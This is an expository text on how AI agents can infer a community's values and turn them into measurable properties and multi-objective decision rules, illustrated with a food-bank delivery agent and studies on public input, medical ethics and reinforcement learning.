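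Observed behaviour shows what people do when a choice requires them to give something up. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding the reward function that would best explain a person's actions, and it requires an assumption about how well people pursue their aims. If a pantry always accepts bread and throws half of it away, the manager may value full shelves or may be bad at predicting demand, and the delivery record fits both explanations. Critics hold that nobody can estimate both a person's rationality and their values from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in a 2018 paper that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

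Behaviour also reflects the options people have. A family without a car can't show that it would prefer the larger pantry across town. Upvotes in an online forum are observed behaviour too, and someone may upvote a post only because it is funny.

### When stated and revealed values differ

Suppose a volunteer driver called Ana rates need 9 out of 10 and short drives 3 on a questionnaire. In the delivery log, she chose a nearby district over a poorer one an hour away on 15 of the 20 shifts when she could pick between them. An agent using her questionnaire answers would send her to the poorer district, but if it used the log, it would conclude that she cares more about short drives than about need.

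The agent could ask Ana about a particular shift. She explains that on weekdays she has to collect her son at five. This fits the log, where the 15 short trips were on weekdays and the five long ones on Saturdays, so she chose the poorer district whenever she was free to. The agent should keep her high rating for need and store the weekday deadline as a separate constraint. If she had also chosen the nearby district on Saturdays, the log would be good evidence that the questionnaire overstated her concern for need.

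Liscio and colleagues propose this kind of follow-up when an agent's estimate of a person's values looks odd. They note that the estimate may be wrong because the list of values is incomplete or the agent has misread the person's behaviour. The person may also simply disagree with everyone else.

Ana may not have had a fixed ranking to discover at all. One proposition accompanying Enrico Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, is that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. If so, an agent should store each answer with its circumstances and be cautious about applying a weekday answer to a Saturday.

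### Asking the public about AI

Large public exercises show how these instruments work and how much influence they give participants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an early one in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. Its request to the public was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

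In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers had screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation reduced the statements to 275.

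The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it, which favours statements that both groups support. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the final cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off only to give the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one. The two documents shared roughly half their concepts, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

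Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want an impartial chatbot may not want one that shares their politics, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

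*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared public views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English. The same people supplied the criteria for CoVal. Without reading the Spec, they each ranked responses to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their rankings, while an AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and the model's earlier training on human preferences may have raised it.

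OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that these included changes to OpenAI's guidelines on political content. OpenAI postponed or rejected others after an internal review. The review considered risks, such as mass manipulation, that participants had no reason to think about when they ranked single responses. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The public therefore influenced the document, but the company decided which disagreements to act on and what the new text should say.

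*Making good*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute (O'Keeffe, 2025), started from the much broader question of what "public good" means and how AI relates to it. It drew on discussions with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Researchers from those communities provided the spaces and relationships for the discussions, which helped the study include people whom AI research often misses. Participants had different politics and backgrounds but shared a concern for fairness, social connection and services that let people live meaningful lives.

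The institute's researchers turned the discussions into four expectations and developed them with participants in a final workshop. The expectations were that AI should be fair and centred on people, care for human and community needs, serve future generations, and be used only where it is necessary and effective. The study was aimed mainly at policymakers and developers. It was not attached to any AI system, so there was no model to change.

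With 47 participants, the study is too small to show how common these views are. Participants doubted that programmes that frame social problems in terms of AI would benefit the public, an objection the larger exercises gave people little chance to raise. Someone asked to rank four chatbot responses can't answer that a chatbot is the wrong tool. Before the food bank asks families how its agent should weigh need against distance, it should ask whether they want an agent to make the decision.

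### When values change

Estimates of a community's values can become outdated. The COVID-19 opinions in the Axies study came from one week in the spring of 2020, during a partial lockdown, and few people would give the same answers today. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should treat values as changing over the long term, but they also point out that people make short-term compromises without giving up a value. For example, an employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation at a manager's request. Similarly, if the volunteers take only short trips during an icy fortnight, the agent shouldn't conclude that they have stopped caring about distant districts.

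No single interval between surveys suits every community. A food bank might ask the same few questions every year, and sooner if a large employer closes, a new district joins or complaints suddenly rise. Some developers already plan for repeated revision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document. Anthropic has started a repeated survey of American attitudes to AI, and nearly 52,000 people answered the first wave in late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). That wave covered hopes and fears about AI, such as curing diseases and losing jobs, so it would need further work before it could guide a model's behaviour.

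Repeated surveys can also show changes that haven't happened. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen families put need first one year, and 54 of another 100 do so the next. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 6-point fall could easily be due to chance. Asking the same families both times makes real changes easier to detect, but leaves out newcomers unless the food bank keeps adding them.

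The simplest formal model gives each value a constant weight, which assumes that the community's values don't change. A more flexible model updates the weight after each survey, for example to 80% of the old weight plus 20% of the latest estimate. If the weight on need starts at 0.70 and the next three surveys all estimate it at 0.50, the agent's weight falls to 0.66, then 0.63, then 0.60. This keeps one unusual survey from changing the deliveries much, but when the community's values really have changed, the agent takes several surveys to catch up. A third model stores separate weights for different circumstances, such as normal weeks and emergencies, and switches between them.

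These models all treat changes in values as coming from outside the agent. But Tzeng and Dignum note that behaviour shapes values as well as the reverse. An agent affects people's behaviour, so it can help produce the values it then satisfies, without anyone intending it. Suppose the van skips a distant district for a year. The district's pantry closes, its volunteers leave, and its families stop expecting food. The next survey, which the food bank hands out at pantries, shows less concern for distant districts. The agent lowers that weight and then scores better for making the same deliveries.

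A formal model can represent this risk only if next year's weights depend on this year's actions as well as this year's weights. The designer must also choose which weights to judge an action by. An agent that tries to score well on future weights has an incentive to push people towards values that are easy to satisfy. Judging each action by the weights people held beforehand removes that incentive, but it would also penalize an agent for changing people's minds with accurate information.

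Some researchers think influencing values can be legitimate. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing a group's norms and values into balance by refining the norms and also "influencing the values of its member actors". A food bank does something similar when it tells volunteers about hunger in a district they have never visited. The volunteers know that the food bank is trying to persuade them and can disagree, unlike a family whose expectations fall because the van never comes.

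The food bank can reduce the risk by having someone other than the agent run the surveys, and by including families in districts the van doesn't serve. It can also keep a record of what the agent told people before they answered. If concern for distant districts falls only where deliveries stopped, the food bank should investigate before it changes the weight.

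## Defining each value so that a machine can measure it

A list of a community's values only names them, and people can measure the same value in different ways. Suppose the food bank's list includes equality, and the board promises extra deliveries to whichever of two districts has the more unequal incomes. Each district has ten households that together earn $10,000 a month.

| District | Monthly household incomes |
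|---|---|
| Northside | Four on $500, five on $1,100, one on $2,500 |
| Southside | Six on $500, one on $1,000, three on $2,000 |

The Gini index is the sum of the income gaps between all 45 pairs of households, divided by the product of the number of households and their total income. That product is $100,000 for both Northside and Southside. In Northside, 20 pairs differ by $600, four by $2,000 and five by $1,400, for a total of $27,000 and an index of 0.27. In Southside, six pairs differ by $500, 18 by $1,500 and three by $1,000, for a total of $33,000 and an index of 0.33. Zero means perfect equality, so Southside is more unequal.

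The Palma ratio is the income of the richest tenth divided by the income of the poorest four-tenths. Northside's ratio is 1.25 ($2,500 to $2,000) and Southside's is 1.0 ($2,000 to $2,000), so Northside is more unequal by this measure.

Both calculations are correct. The Palma ratio leaves out the middle half of the households, and in Southside two of those five households are as poor as the poorest four. An agent that stores only the word "equality" cannot choose between the districts, and a programmer who picks one of the formulas also decides which district gets the food.

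### From abstract values to checkable properties

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose recording such definitions in a structure they call a value taxonomy. An abstract value is at the top and branches into more specific ideas. Each finished branch ends in a property, which is a statement a computer can check.

One example is uHelp, an app that helps people find someone in their social network to lend them chairs or cover a shift. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, so that nobody kept asking for help without offering any. This did not suit a community of volunteers who support older people, because older people usually ask for help without volunteering. These volunteers wanted a balanced workload among the helpers. The taxonomy places both ideas under fairness. One branch ends in a property about the ratio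 of a member's requests to their offers, and the other in a property about how evenly jobs are spread.

People then rate the importance of parts of the taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno use numbers from −1 to 1, where a negative number means opposition to a value. Few people will rate every part, so software fills the gaps, keeping the importance of each general idea within the range set by its branches. A simple average satisfies this constraint. Communities can share a taxonomy and change only the numbers. In the example, the volunteers rate "balanced workload" at 0.9 and the properties for "give and take" at 0, which removes that branch for them.

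The software scores behaviour by multiplying each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies that property, then averaging the products. If two properties have importance 1 and 0.5, and a community's behaviour satisfies them to degrees 0.5 and 0.9, its score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

It is easy to make mistakes when turning an idea into a property. As printed, the paper's formula for give and take requires a member's requests to exceed their offers, which is the opposite of the rule the paper describes in words. An app that used the formula would rate members who ask for more than they offer as the fairest. A builder should test each property on a few cases where everyone already knows the answer.

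Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the abstract ideas and engineers to define the properties. At the food bank, an engineer would then choose between the Gini index and the Palma ratio. The board and the families should at least see which district each formula favours before anyone installs either one.

### A small tree for a hospital

The tree below covers two principles of medical ethics. The importance of each property is invented, and the numbers above it are averages.

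- Good care: 0.7
  - Autonomy: 0.8
    - Staff explained what having or refusing the treatment would mean, unless the patient chose not to know: 0.6
    - Staff followed the patient's wishes about treatment: 1.0
    - Nobody pressed the patient to accept or refuse: 0.8
  - Non-maleficence (avoiding harm): 0.6
    - The patient is in no more discomfort than before: 0.8
    - The patient can manage everyday tasks as well as before: 0.4

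Suppose a well-informed patient freely chooses an operation that leaves them in more pain but just as independent. The operation scores (0.6 + 1.0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.8 on autonomy, which is the maximum. On non-maleficence it scores (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2, out of a possible 0.6. A doctor can see from the tree that the whole loss comes from pain.

If relatives had pressed the patient to agree, the autonomy score would fall only to 0.53, because the other two properties still hold. Many doctors would say such a decision did not respect the patient's autonomy at all. Averaging works better for values that come in degrees, such as comfort, than for rules that nobody should break.

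### Asking doctors what a principle means

The autonomy properties in this tree come from three doctors at Hospital del Mar who are helping Osman's institute define the four principles of medical ethics. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes the collection of annotated cases with which the project began. In one case, a 73-year-old patient had less than six months to live. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable, although the procedure was not considered useful. The annotating doctors recorded that the procedure promoted autonomy and beneficence, and demoted non-maleficence and justice.

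Turning such judgements into formulas was slow. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues report in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* that several months of discussion in 2023 and 2024 produced equations for only beneficence and non-maleficence, and that these reflected the views of only three doctors. Both principles concern consequences, so their formulas compare a patient's condition before and after treatment. The simplest version adds up the improvements, counting any worsening as negative. If discomfort falls from 3 to 1 and dependence on others rises from 1 to 2, the total is 2 − 1 = +1, so the treatment counts as benefiting the patient.

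Autonomy and justice concern duties, so their formulas must check whether an action follows moral norms. The doctors identified three norms for autonomy but none for justice. Judging whether a hospital treated one patient justly requires knowing how it treated similar patients, which a single patient's record doesn't show.

The team therefore designed a questionnaire for a larger group. Medical staff first look through 75 real cases for conflicts between principles, and the researchers vary the details of those cases to create about 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses then each predict how 15 patients would change after a given treatment. In a second round, each of them sees 45 different cases with the predicted changes filled in and marks the treatment's effect on each principle, so every case gets three sets of marks.

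The second round leaves out the diagnosis because the researchers and doctors think it makes no difference to the ethical judgement once the patient's condition is known, even though doctors are trained to always look at it. If they are wrong, patients with the same recorded condition but different diagnoses will need different marks, and no formula that uses only the recorded variables can produce them.

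The algorithm that fits formulas to these marks can combine the variables only by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It looks for the formula with the lowest total of average error and a penalty for each operation. Suppose a formula with one operation misses the marks by 0.40 on average, and a formula with five misses by 0.30. With a penalty of 0.02 per operation, their totals are 0.42 and 0.40, so the algorithm chooses the longer formula. With a penalty of 0.03, they are 0.43 and 0.45, so it chooses the shorter one. The penalty keeps the formulas readable and makes them less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

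*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes the four principles as already formally defined. The questionnaire paper doesn't support that, since it has no norms for justice and presents a study design without fitted formulas. The project has published a way of annotating cases, a list of patient variables, partial definitions and a plan for testing them.

### Learning a reward for each value

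A formula for one treatment compares two moments, but a van's route or a firefighter's shift involves a sequence of decisions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn groundings for such sequences. In their model, each value has its own reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. A sequence's score on a value is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

To learn the rewards, the method needs experts to compare pairs of sequences on one value at a time and judge how much better one is than the other. Each comparison is a number between 0 and 1, given by e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the scores of the first and second sequences. It equals 0.5 if the two sequences promote the value equally, about 0.73 if the first scores one point more, and about 0.88 if it scores two points more. A neural network adjusts its rewards until they reproduce the experts' numbers.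 Where experts cannot judge this precisely, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each sequence on a scale and calculating the comparison from the ratings.

Demonstrations would be a weaker source at this stage because an expert who always takes the best of three actions never reveals which of the other two is worse. Simple preferences also omit how large each gain or loss is, which the agent needs to know when it later trades a gain on one value against a loss on another. If a chain of comparisons links all the sequences, a perfectly trained network recovers their true scores up to a constant, which cannot change their order. This guarantee covers only the sequences the experts compared.

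The method then uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a particular agent's weights from its behaviour. It starts with arbitrary weights and works out how an agent with those weights would act. It compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each situation and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The weights mean little without the units of measurement, so a statement such as "efficiency matters twice as much" must also specify what one unit of efficiency is. In the paper's example, a city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the motorway wins. If the builder recorded travel time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6. The same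 driver with the same weights would then take the city route.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). Containing the fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Evacuating people earns 1.0 for proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned rewards ordered more than 98% of new pairs of sequences correctly under every set of weights tested. The estimated weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

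The simulation also contains a questionable definition of professionalism. The text describes evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the reward table subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows it well. A learning algorithm learns such a rule as accurately as a sensible one, so high accuracy shows that it recovered the definition it was given, but not whether firefighters would accept that definition.

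The other simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai, with rewards for sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The method learned all three rewards almost perfectly, and its simulated drivers chose the same routes as the originals. But it sometimes got the weights a driver gave to these values wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so several sets of weights fit the same trips. The error is harmless if the agent only has to predict routes on this network, but it matters if the agent tells the driver "you care about sustainability", or if a new road is fast but driving on it uses a lot of fuel.

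The results of both tests show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but no people took part in either one. The experts' comparisons came from the known reward functions, and the observed agents were programs with preset weights. The method had direct access to those programs' decision rules, whereas with real people it would have to estimate their habits from a limited number of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a similar approach on real data, but only for single decisions.

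The firefighting simulation comes from work on training. *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes a conceptual framework for building a fire department's values into simulated emergencies, so that trainees practise resolving value conflicts before they face them under pressure. Training is an easier use of a grounding than controlling a robot, because a trainee or instructor can dispute a score. But each department may need its own version. Osman and d'Inverno report in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia had categorically different values.

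### When people mean different things

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people agree on what a value means in a given setting and disagree only about its importance, so their model gives everyone the same grounding and lets only the weights vary. They accept that this assumption can fail, for instance in a multicultural society, but think it is reasonable in some fields, such as for autonomy and beneficence in medicine.

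Evidence from medicine is mixed. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues compiled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. A language model drafted the dilemmas from cases in the medical literature, and physicians edited some of the drafts and rejected more than half. Eight physicians, two or three per case, marked whether each recommendation promoted, violated or was neutral towards the same four principles. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.527.

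In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought a recommendation affected a principle and the other thought it had no effect. Much less often, one thought the recommendation promoted the principle and the other thought it violated the principle.

Such disagreement can still distort the weights. Chandak and colleagues estimate physicians' priorities from their choices, using the same marks for every physician. Suppose an involuntary hold is marked as violating justice, but a physician who sees no issue of justice recommends it. The calculation treats this as evidence that the physician cares little about justice, although it reflects only the physician's view of what justice covers.

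Some of the disagreement may have been about facts. Two physicians with the same idea of harm will give different marks if they have different expectations of how well the patient will recover. The Hospital del Mar questionnaire is better designed to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about the principle, because everyone who marks a case sees the same predicted outcome. If they still disagree, they probably understand the principle differently.

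The assumption fails in the uHelp communities. Suppose researchers describe two ways of running the app and ask 20 single mothers and 20 volunteers which is fairer. Under plan A, people receive help in proportion to what they offer, but a few helpers do most of the work. Under plan B, the helpers share the work evenly, but some people receive help without offering any. Eighteen of the mothers choose A, and 18 of the volunteers choose B. Each plan gets 20 votes in total, so the method scores them as equally fair, which almost nobody believes. When a mother later picks plan A because she thinks it fairer, the model cannot attribute her choice to fairness and will instead attribute it to another value on which A scores higher, such as efficiency.

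Researchers can detect this failure in the data if they ask about one value at a time and record who answered. If the groups differed only about how important each value is, they would give similar answers to "Which plan is fairer?" and different answers to "Which plan do you prefer?" Here they disagree about which plan is fairer. Two people from the same group agree about 81% of the time, and two people from different groups only 18% of the time. If people were just careless or unsure, agreement would also be low within the groups.

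A builder can also fit one grounding to everyone and a separate one to each group, then test them all on answers held back from training. In this example, the pooled grounding would do no better than guessing, while the separate ones would predict about 90% of answers. The groups that differ may not be obvious ones such as mothers and volunteers, so the builder should also look for clusters in the answers.

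The builder can use the taxonomy to replace "fairness" with "balanced give and take" and "balanced workload". Both communities can then probably agree on which plan does better on each, and their remaining disagreement is about how much each value matters, which weights can represent. The builder then has to collect more comparisons, and the new values may be correlated, as fuel use and travel time were in Shanghai. People may also disagree about the narrower terms, for example over whether an offer of help counts if nobody accepts it. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy has separate properties for offering help and for being chosen to help, because a rule that counted only completed jobs would stop members who were willing but not chosen from asking for anything.

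## Writing a decision rule for several values

Once every value has a grounding, the van's agent can score each possible plan on need, equal treatment and whatever else the community cares about. It still needs a decision rule to turn those scores into one choice. Suppose the agent has three plans, with scores between 0 and 1.

| Plan | Need | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to the hungriest district | 0.9 | 0.2 |
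| B: a larger share to the hungriest district | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: the same load to every district | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If one plan were at least as good as another on both values and better on one, the agent could discard the worse plan. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this relation Pareto dominance, and the plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto front. All three plans are on the front, so the agent cannot choose until somebody decides how to weigh need against equal treatment.

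### The weighted sum

The most common rule multiplies each score by the value's weight and adds up:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

With weights of 0.6 on need and 0.4 on equal treatment, plan A scores 0.62, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0.48, so the van follows plan A. (Whose weights to use is a separate problem, because members of the community disagree.)

The weighted sum counts how much each plan gains or loses, and its weights are easy to interpret. With weights of 0.6 on need and 0.4 on equal treatment, a loss of 0.2 on need is worth accepting for any gain above 0.3 on equal treatment. The rule is also easy to program. As *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains, it converts a problem with several rewards into an ordinary problem with one.

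However, a weighted sum will never select plan B, whatever the weights. If need has weight w and equal treatment has weight 1 − w, plan A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and plan C scores 0.9 − 0.7w, while B always scores 0.5. A and C tie at 0.55 when w is 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. B's two scores would have to add up to more than 1.1 for a weighted sum to select it.

Weighted sums cannot find options where the Pareto front curves inwards, which *An Empirical Investigation* calls a fundamental disadvantage. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies, none of which dominates another. A weighted sum finds the two at the extremes and misses the one between them.

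A designer who only tunes weights may never learn that plan B, the compromise, exists. Suppose the food bank finds plan A too unequal and gradually lowers the weight on need. The van keeps following plan A until the weight falls below 0.5, then switches to plan C. The food bank could easily conclude that it has to choose between two extremes. Learning the weights from people's choices doesn't help. If an experienced dispatcher picks plan B every morning, no pair of weights would produce those choices, and an agent that fits weights to them will still pick A or C.

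The designer can change the result by changing the scores. If the agent adds the square roots of the scores with equal weights, B gets 1.41 and A and C get 1.40, so B wins. Square roots give less credit for raising a score that is already high, which may be closer to how people value food. But taking square roots changes the grounding, so the food bank should decide openly whether to do it. Before tuning, the designer should list the plans on the Pareto front, find the ones that no weights can select, and show those plans to the people affected by the result.

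### Priorities, floors and the worst-served value

Other numerical rules treat the same three plans differently.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Highest w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ | A or C |
| Strict priority | Highest s₁, with s₂ only to break ties | A if need comes first, C if equal treatment does |
| Minimum level | Every score at least 0.4 | B |
| Worst-served value | Highest min(s₁, s₂) | B |

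A strict priority order suits a value that no amount of another value could make up for. For example, a hospital might put a patient's survival before the cost of a bed. But lower-ranked values only affect the choice between plans that tie on the higher ones, and numerical scores rarely tie exactly. If need comes first, a plan that scores 0.501 on need beats one that scores 0.500, however badly it treats the other districts.

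Setting a minimum level, or floor, for each value protects them all without ranking them. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes using such a threshold, instead of a weight, to express how important a value is. The more an agent cares about equality, the higher its threshold for it, so an agent that cares little acts only when inequality is severe. Each agent tries to bring its values to a satisfactory level rather than maximize any of them.

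If several plans pass the floors, the agent needs another rule to choose among them. A common one is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which maximises one value among the options that reach a set level on the others. With a floor of 0.4 on equal treatment, plans B and C pass, and B wins because it serves need better. If no plan passes, as would happen here with a floor of 0.6 on both values, the agent needs a fallback. A floor of 0.4 also rejects a plan that scores 0.39 and accepts one that scores 0.40, though few groundings are precise enough to justify that distinction.

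Maximising the score of the worst-served value, often called maximin, always produces an answer and never sacrifices the worst-served value for another. But it ignores everything except the lowest score. Suppose a fourth plan scored 0.49 on need and 0.95 on equal treatment. Maximin would still choose B, giving up 0.45 on equal treatment to gain 0.01 on need. Maximin also assumes that 0.5 on one value is comparable with 0.5 on another, which depends on how the designer built the scales.

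*Double Fairness Policy Learning* uses the weighted Tchebycheff rule, which keeps the weights and can still choose the middle option. The rule measures how far each plan falls short of the best available score on each value, multiplies each shortfall by that value's weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. For the van, it picks B when the weight on need is between about 0.36 and 0.64, A above that range, and C below it. A food bank that wants to adjust its agent gradually would do better with this rule than with a weighted sum.

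### Arguments that values can defeat

An agent can also choose by comparing arguments. In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, each argument promotes a value and may attack other arguments. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The agent acts on arguments that no attack defeats, or that other arguments successfully defend.

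Suppose one argument is that the van should go north because the families there are hungriest. A second argument, based on equal treatment, attacks the first on the grounds that the north had the last three deliveries. The attack fails and the van goes north if the food bank ranks need above equal treatment, but the attack succeeds if it ranks equal treatment higher. A volunteer might then point out that those three vans were half empty, so the north has had no more than its share. This third argument is also based on equal treatment, so it defeats the second, and the argument for going north is accepted again.

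*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes related work that uses such arguments to justify norms and to decide when an agent should break one. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, consider this kind of reasoning transparent and easy to explain. They add that someone has to encode a lot of information by hand, and that the method requires full access to the agents' internal workings, which a platform's host may not have. The ranking also ignores amounts, so a slight gain on need can override a large inequality, as it can under strict priority. The explanations may be worth these drawbacks for a dispatcher who has to defend each decision to angry pantry staff.

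### Many decisions in a row

The van's choices affect one another, since food delivered today is not in the warehouse tomorrow. Researchers represent such problems as a multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states (stock, roads, the time since each district's last delivery), the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* writes the rewards for taking action a in state s as a list:

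R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

A policy, which specifies what to do in each state, therefore earns a list of totals, one for each value.

The designer must then decide when to apply the decision rule. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes three options. The agent can apply the rule to each reward as it arrives, to the totals of each episode (one complete run, such as a month of deliveries), or to the average over many episodes. With a weighted sum, the best policy is the same under all three options, but with other rules it can differ. The table below applies the worst-served-value rule to three policies for the van, using average scores per delivery.

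| Policy | Judged by delivery | Judged by month | Judged by long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plans A and C alternately | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A coin toss each month: all A or all C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The coin toss looks better than plan B on the long-run average, but every month it badly neglects either need or equal treatment. Alternating the plans is an improvement only if people can wait a few days for the balance to return.

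*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging results before judging them when a user cares about many runs, and judging each run separately when a single run matters. For example, a commuter who needs to be on time every day isn't helped by a good average on the day they arrive late. The van's fuel use can be averaged over a year, but a family's missed meals have to be judged on each run because later meals don't make up for them.

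Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested ways to balance game score against harm to animals in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. An agent trained only for score killed at least one in 95% of episodes. They trained other agents with a weighted sum of score and kills, with a limit on the average number of kills, or with a rule that gave almost no credit for the score in any episode with more than one kill. The agents they compared had similar average scores, between 34.2 and 35.3. The weighted-sum agent killed more than one animal in 13.8% of episodes, the agent with the average limit in 1.3%, and the agent with the per-episode rule in 0.4%.

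Part of the gap between 13.8% and 0.4% also comes from a more lenient weight, since the weighted-sum agent killed almost twice as often on average. The agent with the average limit is a fairer comparison because it had nearly the same score and the same rate of kills as the agent with the per-episode rule, and the gap between those two is small. In a second task, about harvesting too much wood, the agent with the per-episode rule broke its limit in 10% of episodes and the agent with the average limit in 55%, but Singh and colleagues consider that task a weaker test. They used one game and three training runs per setting.

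Judging whole episodes makes learning harder. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which values an action at its immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this addition fails for rules other than weighted sums, so the agent's choice must depend on more than the current state. For example, the value of a delivery to the north depends on what the north has already received this month. Singh and colleagues therefore gave their agent a running total for each reward, and set the reward for each step to the resulting change in the utility of those totals. Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility of the final totals.

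### Choosing rules for a whole group

When several vans and pantries share a region, the designer may be unable to control every agent, but can choose the norms they follow. Sierra and colleagues measure how well a norm fits a value by looking at the futures it leads to. A person's preference between two states, with respect to one value, is a number from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better). The norm's alignment is the average of these preferences over every step of every possible future under that norm:

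alignment = (sum of the preferences for all steps) / (number of steps)

Since there are usually too many futures to check, a computer samples some at random.

The example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 6 points each, two who defect get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 9 while the other player gets nothing. One definition of equality measures the gap between the players' totals as a share of the larger total. If both have 6 points and one then defects alone, the totals become 6 and 15 and the gap rises from 0 to 0.6, so the step scores −0.6. A progressive tax that takes 5 of the 9 points leaves totals of 6 and 10, so the same step scores −0.4.

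Sierra and colleagues compared the progressive tax with no tax and with a flat tax of one third, sampling 20,000 futures of ten rounds each. When one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the progressive tax fitted this definition of equality best. When both chose at random, all three fitted it equally well. For a player who cared only about personal gain, no tax was always best or tied for best. A norm's alignment therefore depends on how people behave under it, and a food bank that tests a rule on imaginary pantries may get a different result when real pantries use it.

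The measure also gives every possible future the same weight, however unlikely, which Sierra and colleagues acknowledge as a simplification. With this definition of equality, the changes along a path add up to the difference between its first and last states, so a society that passes through years of severe inequality and recovers scores the same as one that was equal throughout.

### A search for the best taxes

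Montes and Sierra use the measure to find norms. They score each simulated future by its final state and search for the norms with the highest average score. In their example, 200 agents start with random wealth and 10 of them try to evade tax. Four norms set the tax rate for each fifth of the population, each fifth's share of the money the state pays back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine.

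The example has two values, equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, so it runs from −1 to 1. Fairness, the principle that evaders should end up poor, is 2 × the proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A genetic algorithm searched for the best norms by repeatedly combining the best candidates to produce new ones. It tested each candidate on 500 simulations of ten rounds.

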